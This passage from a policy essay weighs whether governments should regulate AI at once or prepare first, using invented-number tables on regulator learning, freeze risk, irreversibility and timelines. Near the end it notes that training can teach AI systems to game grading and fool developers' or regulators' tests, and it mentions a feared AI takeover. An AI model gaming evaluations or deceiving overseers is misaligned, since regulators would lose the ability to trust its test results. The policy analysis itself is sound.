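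Ball gives several reasons for distrusting a single government regulator. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and overseeing AI will probably require using it. Congress underfunds work it claims to support, such as enforcing the popular controls on chip exports. AI also threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of which could lobby a central regulator to hold it back. Most discussions of regulatory capture focus on AI companies, but these groups are powerful too.

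The plan needs less state capacity than licensing every model, since the commission would oversee only a few private bodies. It still needs a fair amount, because the commission has to judge whether applicants are technically competent and independent of the industry, audit them, investigate failures and revoke licences. Its staff must be able to recognise a bad safety evaluation, and governments struggle to hire people with that skill. The plan also relies on the courts, because protection from lawsuits matters little to a company that doesn't expect to lose one.

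The developer would choose its regulator and presumably pay for it, which is roughly the arrangement that produced false audit reports for Gujarat's factories. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a private regulator's licence, every developer that regulator certified loses its legal protection, which gives companies a reason to avoid lax regulators. Ball admits that this is a blunt penalty. A commission might hesitate to strip three of the largest AI companies of protection at once, much as Gujarat's regulator hesitated to close factories. Smaller penalties for smaller failures would be more credible. Ball also suggests ending the protection above a certain amount of damage, so developers could still be sued over the worst disasters even if their regulator was lax.

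### A five-year example

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show what the choice depends on. Suppose AI does harm worth 100 a year, and a rule costs 20 a year, including what companies spend to comply. The regulator can prevent 10% of the harm at first. Each year of enforcing the rule adds 15 percentage points, while a year of preparation without the rule adds 10 points and costs 5. The table compares regulating at once with preparing for one year and then regulating. The last column shows a regulator that starts badly and never improves, perhaps because firms have learned to evade it or officials have got used to overlooking violations, as happens to some agencies that take on too much too soon.

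| Year | Harm prevented if the government regulates at once | Harm prevented if it prepares for a year first | Harm prevented if it regulates at once and the regulator freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 35 | 10 |
| 4 | 55 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 70 | 65 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 50 |
| Cost of the rule | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Cost of preparing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 100 | 85 | −50 |

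A government that does nothing for a year and then regulates gets a net benefit of only 50, because the delay reduces the benefit and the government learns nothing in the meantime.

Let *f* be the chance of a freeze, and assume that a year of preparation removes the risk. Regulating at once is then worth 100 − 150*f* on average, which exceeds the 85 from preparing first only if *f* is below 10%. So the government should regulate at once only if it is more than 90% confident that its regulator will learn.

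Preparation may not remove the risk of freezing. If a prepared regulator is just as likely to freeze, but at 20% instead of 10%, preparing is worth 85 − 90*f*. Regulating at once is then better if *f* is below one in four.

The answer also depends on how fast officials learn without a rule to enforce. If they learn 15 points from a year of preparation, as much as from a year of regulating, then preparing first nets 105 and beats regulating at once, even with no risk of a freeze. The two strategies do equally well if officials learn 13.75 points from the year of preparation. The evidence from real regulators is mixed. Britain's institute learned a lot from voluntary testing, but the FDA got safety data on new drugs only when the law required it.

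If the first rule cost less than 10 a year, it would be worth having even if the regulator's capacity never grew, so there would be little reason to delay it. A duty to report incidents might cost that little, though it would probably prevent less harm than a stricter rule.

### Mistakes that last

So far the example assumes that the harm is real. Now suppose nobody knows whether it is, but everyone will find out after a year. If there turns out to be no harm, a government that regulated at once will have wasted 20 if it can repeal the rule, or 100 over the five years if it can't. A government that prepared will have wasted 5, and one that waited will have wasted nothing.

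| Strategy | Net benefit if the harm is real | Net benefit if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate at once, repeal possible | 100 | −20 |
| Regulate at once, repeal impossible | 100 | −100 |
| Prepare for a year | 85 | −5 |
| Wait for a year | 50 | 0 |

Waiting comes out best only if the chance that the harm is real is below one in eight. Above that, preparing is best until the chance reaches 50%, or 86% if the government can't repeal the rule. If the only options were to regulate or wait, regulating would need a 29% chance of real harm when repeal is possible and 67% when it isn't. The case for holding back is therefore stronger when rules are hard to repeal, and Winter and Bullock's point that regulation tends to persist is a good reason to give rules expiry dates. The assumption that everyone learns the truth after a year favors waiting, because someone has to investigate to find it out.

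The risk of irreversible harm is a reason not to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about building on wild land, showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, it is worth giving up something to keep the other choice open. Releasing a dangerous model that anyone can copy is also irreversible, while most laws can at least in principle be repealed. The usual benefit of waiting is that a government can learn from the first accidents, which doesn't help if the first one is a catastrophe.

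But a weak regulator can't prevent much of the catastrophe either. Suppose that the harm, if real, also includes a 5% chance in the first year of a permanent loss worth 5,000, or 250 on average. A regulator that stops a tenth of the harm saves 25 by starting a year earlier, which leaves an expected loss of 225. Someone who fears an irreversible disaster in the next year should care more about slowing the dangerous activity than about when an ordinary rule starts.

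Winter and Bullock object that delay can also cause irreversible harm. AI might prevent a pandemic or a war, and the deaths of people waiting for a cure can't be undone. They also doubt that restraint in democracies would reduce the risk while research continues elsewhere. These are reasonable objections to a long unilateral halt, but they apply much less to a reporting duty, which causes almost no delay.

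### Three years or fourteen

How long a government has to prepare depends on how fast AI improves, and experts disagree widely about that. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has warned of an AI takeover, and anyone who thinks one could happen soon will see little time to prepare. The researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to automate work more slowly than many others in the field do, which would give governments more time.

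We can apply the invented numbers to a short period of three years and a long one of 14 if we assume that the regulator never prevents more than 70% of the harm. The last column shows the highest chance of a freeze at which regulating immediately is still better than preparing for a year, again assuming that preparation prevents a freeze.

| Years available | Regulate at once | Prepare for a year | Regulate at once, regulator freezes | Highest acceptable chance of a freeze |
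|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 10 | −30 | 11% |
| 5 | 100 | 85 | −50 | 10% |
| 14 | 550 | 535 | −140 | 2% |

With 14 years available, a one-year delay does little harm compared with the lasting damage from a bad start, so preparing looks better. With three years, regulating immediately is slightly better, but neither strategy achieves much because time runs out before the regulator becomes competent.

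Christiano, though, worries about a takeover rather than a steady yearly harm. If there is also a 10% chance of a disaster in the third year that does 10,000 in harm, and the regulator reduces that chance by the same percentage as other harm, then regulating at once is worth 415, preparing for a year 360, and doing nothing zero. Regulating at once is now the better choice at a freeze risk of up to 16%.

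That assumption is probably too optimistic about regulators. Training rewards AI systems for high scores, which can teach them to game the grading, and a system that can fool its developer's tests might also fool a new agency's. Three years is also very little time to hire, so a government expecting a takeover that soon would have to borrow experts and pass emergency rules before its own staff were ready.

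With 14 years, a government can train its own people and correct an early mistake. It would also have to keep retraining them, because what officials learn from the models of 2027 may not help with those of 2035.

Across these cases, the freeze risk a government can accept ranges from 2% to 16%, depending mostly on how long it has and how bad the worst outcome could be. Nobody has measured how often a bad start permanently damages a regulator, so a real government can't use the calculation to tell whether its own freeze risk is acceptable.
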